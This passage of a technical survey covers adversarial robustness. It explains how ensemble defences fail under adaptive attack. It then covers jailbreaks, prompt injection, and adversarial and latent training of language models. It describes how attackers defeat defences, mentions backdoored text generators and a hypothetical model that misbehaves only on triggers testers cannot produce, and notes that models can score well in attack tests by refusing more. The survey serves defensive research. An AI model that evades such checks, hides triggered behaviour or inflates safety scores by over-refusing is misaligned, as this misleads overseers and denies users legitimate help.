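| In pairs | 15% | 60% |

If three models each fail on 40 of every 100 attacked inputs, their majority vote can fail on as many as 60. This happens when each of the three possible pairs fails together on a different 20 inputs. The vote can't fail on more than 60 because the models fail 120 times in total, and each wrong vote requires at least two of them to fail.

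Adding members to an ensemble helps a great deal if their failures are independent. If each member fails on 40% of inputs, a majority vote of 15 fails on 21% and a vote of 101 on about 2%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, when failures are independent, the ensemble's failure rate falls exponentially with its size. But even a modest amount of shared failure limits how far the rate can fall. If the members all succeed or fail together on a random 20% of inputs, and independently on the rest, the vote fails on at least 8% of all inputs (0.2 × 40%), however many members it has.

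The correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote will be. Suppose three models each err on half of all questions, and each pair errs together on a quarter, just as if the errors were independent. The vote could fail on a quarter of the questions, if all three err on that quarter and only one errs on each of the rest, or on three quarters, if exactly two err whenever any do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore counts joint failures directly, using 67 models. On a set of mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

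### What averaging guarantees

For averaged probabilities, there is a guarantee that needs no assumption about independence. It holds for any convex loss, meaning that the loss at an average of several probabilities is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, −ln p, is convex. Let K be the number of members and Lₖ the loss of member k. For every allowed change δ,

ensemble loss at x + δ ≤ (1/K) × Σ Lₖ(x + δ) ≤ (1/K) × Σ max Lₖ(x + δ′)

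where each maximum runs over all allowed changes δ′. The left inequality is convexity. The right one holds because no change can hurt a member more than that member's own worst change. The final expression doesn't depend on δ, so it also limits the ensemble's loss under the ensemble's worst change. Averaging over inputs gives

robust loss of the ensemble ≤ mean of the members' robust losses

The ensemble often does better than this limit, because the attacker has to use one change against all the members at once.

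An ensemble may do worse than its best member. If one member assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right label for an attacked image and another assigns 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6 and a loss of 0.51, which is lower than the mean but higher than the first member's loss.

The guarantee doesn't apply to error counts either. The 0/1 loss isn't convex, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction becomes wrong, so a vote can fail on 60% of inputs when each member fails on 40%. The guarantee also applies only to the true robust loss, not to the loss under a particular attack.

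### Why models fail together

Even people working separately make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The models in an ensemble often share weaknesses because developers train them on the same photographs, with the same wrong labels and the same weather conditions missing. If the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are part of the data, every network can learn them. An image altered to exploit those patterns in one network will then often fool another, which researchers call transfer.

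Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured how well attacks transfer between models on ImageNet, using a single-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 16/256 of its range. Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 69.6% of images altered to fool it, and 43.8% of images altered to fool a different network, Inception v4. The transferred attack therefore raised the error rate by almost half as much as the direct one.

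Members that share no features can also be easy to fool together. Suppose three copies of the linear classifier each use a separate set of 100 features. Under an L2 limit, fooling one copy takes a change of 0.8 and fooling two takes 1.13 (0.8 × √2), so the majority vote is somewhat harder to overturn than a single copy's prediction. Under an L-infinity limit, a change of just over 0.08 per feature fools one copy, and the same limit allows an attacker to fool all three because every feature can be changed by that amount.

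### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training uses several models during training but produces only one. It addresses the problem that a network trained against a single-step attack can lower its training loss by masking its gradient. An Inception v3 trained against a single-step attack had an error of 26.6% under that attack, 36.3% under the same attack transferred from Inception v4, and 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

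In the new method, other networks with fixed weights generate some of the adversarial examples. The network being trained can't make those examples weaker, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested the method with attacks designed against networks that weren't used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Error under the worst transferred attack |
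|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | With two other networks | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | With three other networks | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | With two other networks | 20.2% | 27.0% |

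The gains apply only against attackers who can't see inside the model. Against stronger attacks with full access to the model, the new networks were about as vulnerable as the older adversarially trained ones.

The Inception ResNet came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition between attacks and defences. In the final round, the winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the attacks, but only 11.8% under some of them. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, achieved by an entry that made random changes to images before passing them to the published Inception ResNet.

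*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that training on attacks against several models also made detectors of faked images more robust. The benefit shrank on fakes from other datasets.

### Ensemble defences under adaptive attack

Researchers also hoped that several weak defences might add up to a strong one. Warren He and colleagues, who defeated feature squeezing, also combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other teams had designed separately. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier and evade all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. Both changes are too small to see. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

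Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make the members differ. Their training method lets every member give the right label a high probability but rewards members for spreading the remainder over different wrong labels. For a photograph of a dog, one member might favour "cat", "deer" and "horse" as alternatives, while another favours "car", "ship" and "truck". For two members, their measure of diversity is

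diversity = 1 − cos²(angle between the members' lists of wrong-label probabilities)

which is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if they have no label in common. In an ensemble of three networks on CIFAR-10, each member became slightly less accurate on clean images, but the error of the ensemble fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Under PGD with a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

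Pang and colleagues ran PGD for only ten small steps. In the 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

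Two more ensembles among the thirteen did little better. In one, each member answers a yes-or-no question about the class, and the answers together work like an error-correcting code that tolerates a few wrong bits. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. That result should have been a warning sign, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. The other ensemble takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average, which reduced the vote's accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031.

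An ensemble again seemed to rival adversarial training in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). They gave a network noisy copies of each image at four resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. They had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. Averaging the predictions would let an attacker concentrate on one member of the ensemble until its score dominated the result. Their method, CrossMax, instead shifts the scores so that no single member or class can dominate, then takes the median or another middle-ranking score for each class. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

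In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code, because the larger models behind the 72% were not public. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%. CrossMax was masking the gradient, so they attacked a copy that used a plain average and transferred the adversarial examples to the original, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise and adding standard refinements reduced it to 11.3%.

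| Ensemble defence | Data and limit | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting code | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Multiple resolutions | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Multiple resolutions | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The last two rows are based on only 100 images each, and an image counts as a failure if either of two adaptive attacks succeeded. Fort found that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation had allowed changes up to ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

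### Diversity since 2025

Making each member more robust can make the ensemble less diverse. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes networks trained so that input changes affect their outputs less. Each network became more robust, but attacks transferred between them more often, which limited the ensemble's robustness. *AdROD* (2026), an ensemble of object detectors for self-driving cars, gives each member its own random transformation of the image. This lowered attack success by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying only the members' weights. The multi-resolution defence also used random transformations, so the gain needs to be confirmed with attacks designed to average over the transformations.

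Without such measures, an ensemble may not improve robustness. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors. Transferred attacks succeeded 60% of the time against majority voting and 55% of the time against averaging. In the robustness test, the ensembles were on average less accurate than two of the single models.

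Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks. If two of three members have certificates for the right label on an image, no allowed change to the image can overturn the vote. If each member has certificates for 60% of images, the vote is certified on between 40% and 90% of all images, depending on how much the members' certified images overlap. *CEAR* (2026) combined certification with diversity training and found that the best way to weight the members depends on the size of the change.

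Mixing different kinds of model can also recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Of the 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared, it came closest to the best ordinary model's accuracy on clean images, trailing by 4.3 points, while the average hardened model trailed by 12.0.

Shared weaknesses also matter when different organisations each run a single model. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models:

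systemic robustness = smallest number of inputs that together fool the share / number of models in the pool

Systemic robustness is 0.1 if two altered images are enough to fool 17 of 20 models, and 0.85 if each of the 17 needs its own image. In one experiment, 20 varied digit classifiers were trained further on labels from a common teacher network. The attacker then needed substantially fewer images to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. A developer who tested each model separately would have missed the change. Pools of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model also had lower estimated systemic robustness than the original pools.

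### Fog, noise and one larger model

Ensembles should help more against accidental disturbances, such as fog, than against attacks designed to fool most of the models at once. How much they help depends on what the system duplicates. Averaging the images from three cameras with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.7 (√3). Three models that read one camera all receive the same noise, so they can differ only in how they respond to it.

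The standard method is the deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the probabilities. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members were often enough. They did well partly because networks trained from different starting weights tend to make different confident mistakes on unfamiliar images. Averaging makes those mistakes less confident, which lowers the cross-entropy even when the top label stays the same.

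In 2022, Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could match a deep ensemble's robustness to shifted data and its estimates of uncertainty. An ensemble's performance on shifted data was roughly what its performance on ordinary data predicted, so it was a better classifier overall rather than an unusually robust one. A fair test therefore compares an ensemble with a larger single model that uses a similar amount of computation. Weight averaging, which Rebuffi and colleagues liken to an ensemble of snapshots from one training run, needs less computation than an ensemble because only one network has to run.

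The best single model can be more accurate than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

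### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can also show when to distrust its answer. If two members give different labels for a sign, at least one must be wrong, and the car can slow down or consult another sensor. If three members each err independently on 10% of inputs with two possible labels, all three agree on 73% of inputs, and only 0.14% of those unanimous answers are wrong. The system has to handle the remaining 27% another way. If the three always make the same errors, they never disagree, and 10% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

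Pang and colleagues used their diversity measure to detect adversarial examples and found it effective against attacks that ignored the detector. Warren He and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defense, using an ensemble for handwritten digits that combines a general classifier with specialists for groups of easily confused digits. They altered every image they tried so that the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agreed on a wrong digit of the attacker's choice, which left no disagreement to detect. The ensemble was harder to attack than a single classifier, requiring an average L2 change of 2.50 rather than 1.38.

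Models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer even without an attacker. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four language models from two companies all answered 6 of 46 science questions wrongly. The sample is too small to show how often such models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses far more data, including results for 349 models on one leaderboard. On another leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate ones may make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

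An attacker may also want an ensemble's members to disagree. If a driverless shuttle stops whenever its classifiers give different answers, a sticker that fools just one of them is enough to make the shuttle block the road.

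## Language models and inputs without a distance limit

A language model takes text, such as a question or an email to summarise, and produces text in reply. Developers train chatbots and software agents built on such models to refuse certain requests, and attackers try to get round the refusals. The user writes the attack in a jailbreak, whereas in a prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Both attacks change the model's input, but the robust loss used for photographs requires a perturbation set S, and nobody can write down S for text.

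### Meaning is not a distance

Counting changed words can't separate edits that should leave the correct answer the same from edits that should change it. "Never reveal the PIN" and "always reveal the PIN" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a Finnish translation of either sentence changes every word and keeps the meaning. For photographs, limiting the change in each pixel value to 8/255 separates the two kinds of edits fairly well.

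Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, keep the formula but describe the set by meaning:

robust loss = E[ max L(t(x), y) ], where the maximum runs over every transformation t that leaves the right answer y unchanged

A person can often judge whether a particular rewording belongs to this set, but nobody can list the whole set in advance or search it efficiently. An attack still gives a lower bound on the robust loss, as it does for images, but no certificate gives an upper bound. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

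A jailbreak does not have to stay close to an original input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so image researchers had to limit the change. But no input should make a chatbot explain how to build explosives. Testers therefore replace the perturbation set with a class of requests, such as a list of 200 harmful behaviours, and let the attacker word each request freely. Some researchers think this makes the defender's task simpler, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model must never output, or to test that it never does.

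Prompt injection changes the formula in another way. Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider an attacker who plants a text without knowing what the user will ask or what private data the model will see. The attacker wants the one text that succeeds most often:

injection risk = max E[ success of text a ], where the maximum runs over every text a that the attacker could plant

The maximum is now outside the average, so the injection risk is never higher than the average of the worst cases. Suppose one text works on half of all users and a second text works on the other half. An attacker who could choose a text for each user would always succeed, but one who must send everybody the same text succeeds half the time. Shi and colleagues still worry most about the injection risk, because an attack that works in many inboxes takes little effort to make and can reach many people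 at once.

### Failure rate, effort and wrongful refusals

When there is no distance limit, a tester has to specify the attacker's budget instead, such as a number of attempts, an amount of computing or hours of human work. The failure rate is then the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within that budget. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, so a failure rate can't be interpreted without its budget, just as a robust loss can't be interpreted without its radius.

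Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Deciding whether three paragraphs of advice are harmful is harder than checking whether a classifier answered "stop", and testers usually use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it would be useless to a criminal, and attackers can fool the judge too. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

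Failure rates also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. If one chatbot complies with a harmful request at once and another complies only on the tenth attempt, both have a failure rate of 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much computation an attack uses before it has succeeded on half the requests. Cryptographers have long rated codes similarly, by the work needed to break them.

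A model's failure rate and the effort needed to break it are not enough without a third measure, the rate of wrongful refusals. A chatbot that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero, and no amount of effort can break it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) warns that a model can score better in attack tests by refusing more often, without being harder to break when it does engage.

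### Adversarial training on text

The training loop resembles the one for images, but finding and labelling the attacks takes more work:

1. People or a search program look for inputs that the current model handles badly.
2. A person, a judge model or a piece of code decides what the right behaviour would have been.
3. The developers train the model on these inputs, mixed with ordinary ones so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.
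4. The search starts again against the new model.

An attacker can't change a word gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks on text than on images. Rando and colleagues say that people still find worse failures than automated methods do.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, automated the process of attacking a model and training it on the attacks at OpenAI. They trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a ranking of instructions, in which the system's operator outranks the user and the user outranks text from a web page. An attacking model proposes a message, is told whether it made GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking instruction, and revises it until no attempts remain. The final message becomes a training example. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, to avoid relying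 on an unreliable judge. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

### The injury classifier of 2022

Redwood Research, a safety research group, made an early attempt to train a language model against attackers with no distance limit. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a deliberately simple task. One model adds a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier is meant to reject the sentence if it introduces an injury to any character. An injury that the classifier misses stands in for a catastrophe.

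The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly drawn from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier would still accept. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

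| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training appears to have had no effect on how the classifier handled ordinary text, but it doubled the work for people trying to break it. A contractor could still find a failure in under an hour, so the classifier was far from safe against a determined attacker.

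These results don't conflict, because the contractors searched for failures that ordinary stories seldom contain. The first classifier also left very little room for improvement on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues set it to reject any snippet whose injury score exceeded about 0.2%, and this strictness, rather than the adversarial training, kept the misses so low. The contractors' tool accepted a failure at any score below 5%, which is easier to achieve than a score below 0.2%.

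The test on ordinary text was also too small to show a modest improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between 0.01% and 0.3%. A tester would need about 60,000 injurious snippets to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.08% to 0.04%. Only 2.4% of the ordinary snippets were injurious, so the tester would have to label about 2.4 million snippets to find that many.

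Time to a failure is a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is searching. The failures the contractors found later were mostly borderline. The worst of ten sampled against the first classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that a character's father had died. When the researchers ran their own attacks on the classifiers, however, they found more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. The 26-minute figure therefore depends on the contractors and their tool as well as the classifier.

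The strict setting would also be hard to use elsewhere, because a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences caused few problems here because the story generator tried again, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

### Training on altered activations

Some failures may have triggers that no contractor or search program will find. Researchers have tried to get at these by altering the model's activations, the numbers that it computes between reading an input and giving an answer. Let f be the part of the model that turns the input into activations at a chosen layer, and g the part that turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, so the model computes g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training changes the activations instead:

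minimise E[ max L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

The maximum runs over changes δ up to a set size. Activations are continuous numbers even when the input is text, so PGD works on them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a change to the activations may trigger a harmful behaviour without anyone having to find the words that would.

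Like interval bound propagation, the method is a relaxation, because it includes activations that no real text produces. If it also included every activation that an attacker's text could produce, the maximum loss would be an upper bound on the robust loss, but nobody can check whether it does. The method also reintroduces a distance limit, which is harder to interpret for activations than for pixels. A person can make sense of a change of 8/255 in a pixel, but Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the size of a change to activations.

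They tried the method on the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, and tested the classifiers on the snippets that people had written as attacks. Altering a deeper layer improved the balance between ordinary and attacked performance by only about 1% more than altering the numbers that represent each input word. Neither method used written attacks in training, so the experiment doesn't show that either could replace the contractors. On ImageNet the advantage was much larger, 68% over ordinary adversarial training, when they tested the networks on 18 kinds of attack left out of training.

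In text generators with backdoors, some settings of both kinds of adversarial training made the backdoor harder to remove. The results depended heavily on which layer was altered, and the researchers didn't test jailbreaks.

### Model size, training and time to think

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist attack better. They turned models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, so that a failure was a wrong label. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

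Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They were also more robust when the attacker put the hostile text in a slightly different part of the input, though no model was reliably robust when the position was very different.

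Attackers can use more computation too. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling theirs. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much each time, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much as at the start and the attacker only about 58 times. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could gain the advantage in the long run if that trend continues. Their evidence comes mainly from classifiers much smaller than current chatbots, and the scaling laws for images are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating this way.

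Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of model size depends on the attack. They attacked three chat models from the Qwen2.5 family with a computationally intensive gradient-based search and with ready-made templates that need little computation. The table gives the computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, that each attack used before it succeeded on half the requests.

| Parameters | Gradient search: computation | Gradient search: success after ten steps | Templates: computation | Templates: success after ten steps |
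|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of this increase comes from the model's size rather than its resistance, since each query to a model with 14 times as many parameters takes more computation. The success rates are better evidence of resistance. They show a real gain against the attack that needs more computation but hardly any against the one that needs less, which a sensible attacker would try first.

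Further training can also reduce robustness. In another family, Tulu 3, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of training, which used example answers, and on 90% after the last stage. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded 98% of the time against the original Qwen3 and 75% against a version with extra safety training, but the success rate of the gradient search was higher against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36%.

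Another option is to let reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on two early ones from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction to give a wrong result, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and extra computation usually improves ordinary answers as well, so there was no trade-off with clean accuracy. The benefit was unreliable on requests for harmful advice, because attackers often found a wording for which it was unclear whether an answer broke the rules, and extra computation can't resolve that ambiguity.

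### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

A fixed test, which replays the same attacks against every model, takes little compute and is repeatable. However, adaptive attacks, the accepted standard for testing image defences, usually reveal much lower robustness in language models too. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against 12 recent defences. The original tests of most of those defences had found attack success rates near zero.

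*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller but still large gap. Averaged over several defences of one model, the highest success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points. Some defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. To save computation, the adaptive tests used only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

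The training by Guo and colleagues held up better than most. Their model got an almost perfect score on OpenAI's fixed test for prompt injection. Against people who adapted their attacks to it, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. That is a large improvement, but about one attack in eight still worked despite the model's score on the fixed test. Wrongful refusals fell sharply on tasks like those used in training but barely changed on another set. In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

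Such gains may not last from one version to the next, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence about its successor. The 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's models reports a failure rate of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for the later Fable 5, but 8.19% for the minor update that followed. The failure rate against the kind of attack that needs the fewest resources rose from 0.42% to 7.63% with that update.

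Outsiders may also test language models less thoroughly than they tested image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 published defences in earlier research, but there will probably be fewer such re-evaluations now because attacks on large models cost so much. If so, some defences may remain unbroken only because attacking them is too expensive.

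### Whether the search for attacks can end

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers should train models on difficult inputs. Good supervision can reward the right behaviour on training inputs, but the model will later receive other inputs. Developers should therefore create new inputs, especially informative or potentially dangerous ones, and train on those too. Data augmentation is a simple way to widen the range of inputs, while adversarial search focuses on the failures with the worst consequences.

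Shah and colleagues doubt, however, that repeated adversarial search will eventually produce a robust model, because each round may remove only the kind of attack that is easiest to find. In the hardest case, a model deliberately misbehaves only when it sees something a tester can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Training on altered activations might help by creating the internal state the model would have if it had seen the factors. The alterations would need limits, since some could make the model believe that the developer wants the harmful action. Shah and colleagues also recommend checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it, because good behaviour under a check used in training may mean only that the check can no longer detect the model's faults.

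FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, took a bleaker view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). As far as its researchers knew, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even highly capable systems remained vulnerable. The researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. Go should have been a hard case for the attacker, since Go programs are built to resist opponents. The researchers estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They counted it as solved if only nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

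The essay concedes that attacks on image classifiers had become harder and that more capable models are often more robust. Newer evidence supports this. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, although they add that no one can list every attack. The scaling study by Howe and colleagues, several of them at FAR.AI, leaves open the possibility that defenders will eventually gain the advantage. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models generally resist attacks better, but think robustness has improved against average attacks and barely at all in the worst case.

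FAR.AI's own later tests fit that description. In a 2025 experiment described on its *Research* page, conventional attacks never succeeded against safeguards with several layers of filters, but a new attack succeeded 71% of the time. According to the page, such testing has also helped developers improve their safeguards.

The claim that every system is exploitable is hard to refute by testing, because its proponents can always say that an unbroken system has not yet faced a serious attack. Evidence can count against the claim if researchers measure how much effort a successful attack takes. If that effort kept rising faster than attackers' resources, the remaining weaknesses would matter less and less in practice. In the injury experiment, the time a contractor needed for a successful attack doubled to 26 minutes.

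## Does a low loss show that a system is safe?

Suppose a developer hardens a model, measures the loss that remains, finds it low and concludes that the system can withstand errors. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The tested disturbances cover those that the system will meet.
2. The measured loss is close to the true loss.
3. The loss reflects the harm that errors would do.
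4. The model's result carries over to the whole system.
5. The result lasts after deployment.

Therefore, the system can withstand errors.

If the developer gives each premise an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59% (0.9⁵). The system may be safe even if one premise is false, but the low loss would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### Premise 1: the tests cover what the system will meet

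This premise is easiest to defend for a system that works in a narrow setting. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) works through part of the safety argument for a driverless regional train, whose camera software has to find the track in each image. The paper derives a list of difficult conditions from a technical description of where and when the train runs. These include sensor noise, bad light, bad weather, dirt on the lens and partly hidden track. Each condition has its own threshold, based on how likely and how severe it is, so a good score in noise can't make up for a bad one in rain.

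The list leaves out attacks because the risk analysis put the chance that someone would design adversarial examples for the train at close to zero. The safety case contains a written argument for this omission, which experts in safety, AI and railways must approve. This is a reasonable way to limit a test, but it makes premise 1 depend partly on a judgement about attackers, which no measured loss can confirm. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a list is complete, and they ask for a separate search for unknown conditions in which the software does badly.

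Gaps in the list would matter less if models that did well on some disturbances generally did well on others. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory tested this in a project funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers used five measures of reliability to evaluate more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images.

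| Measure | Example for a tumour classifier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | Images from the type of scanner that supplied the training data |
| Accuracy on slightly different data | Images from another hospital's scanner |
| Detection of unfamiliar data | Flagging a new type of tumour instead of guessing |
| Calibration | Of the images with a predicted tumour risk below 1%, fewer than 1% contain a tumour |
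| Robustness to attack | Images that someone has altered to fool the classifier |

The researchers varied the training data, model design and training procedure. Almost every change improved only one measure. Data augmentation affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar data. Methods for improving calibration generally improved nothing else.

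The main exception was pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a loosely related task and then adapt it. Pretraining raised a combined reliability score by over 10% compared with training from scratch, mostly by improving robustness, but it slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. Pretraining on images paired with text worked best.

CSET concludes that developers may be able to combine several changes that each improve one measure without harming the rest. It also warns that if each change improves only one measure, properties that nobody measured, including real-world performance, may not have improved. Mintun and colleagues found a similar limit within a single measure, where augmentation helped most with corruptions that resembled the training images. Pretraining gives some reason to expect wider benefits, although a pretrained model from elsewhere may contain a backdoor.

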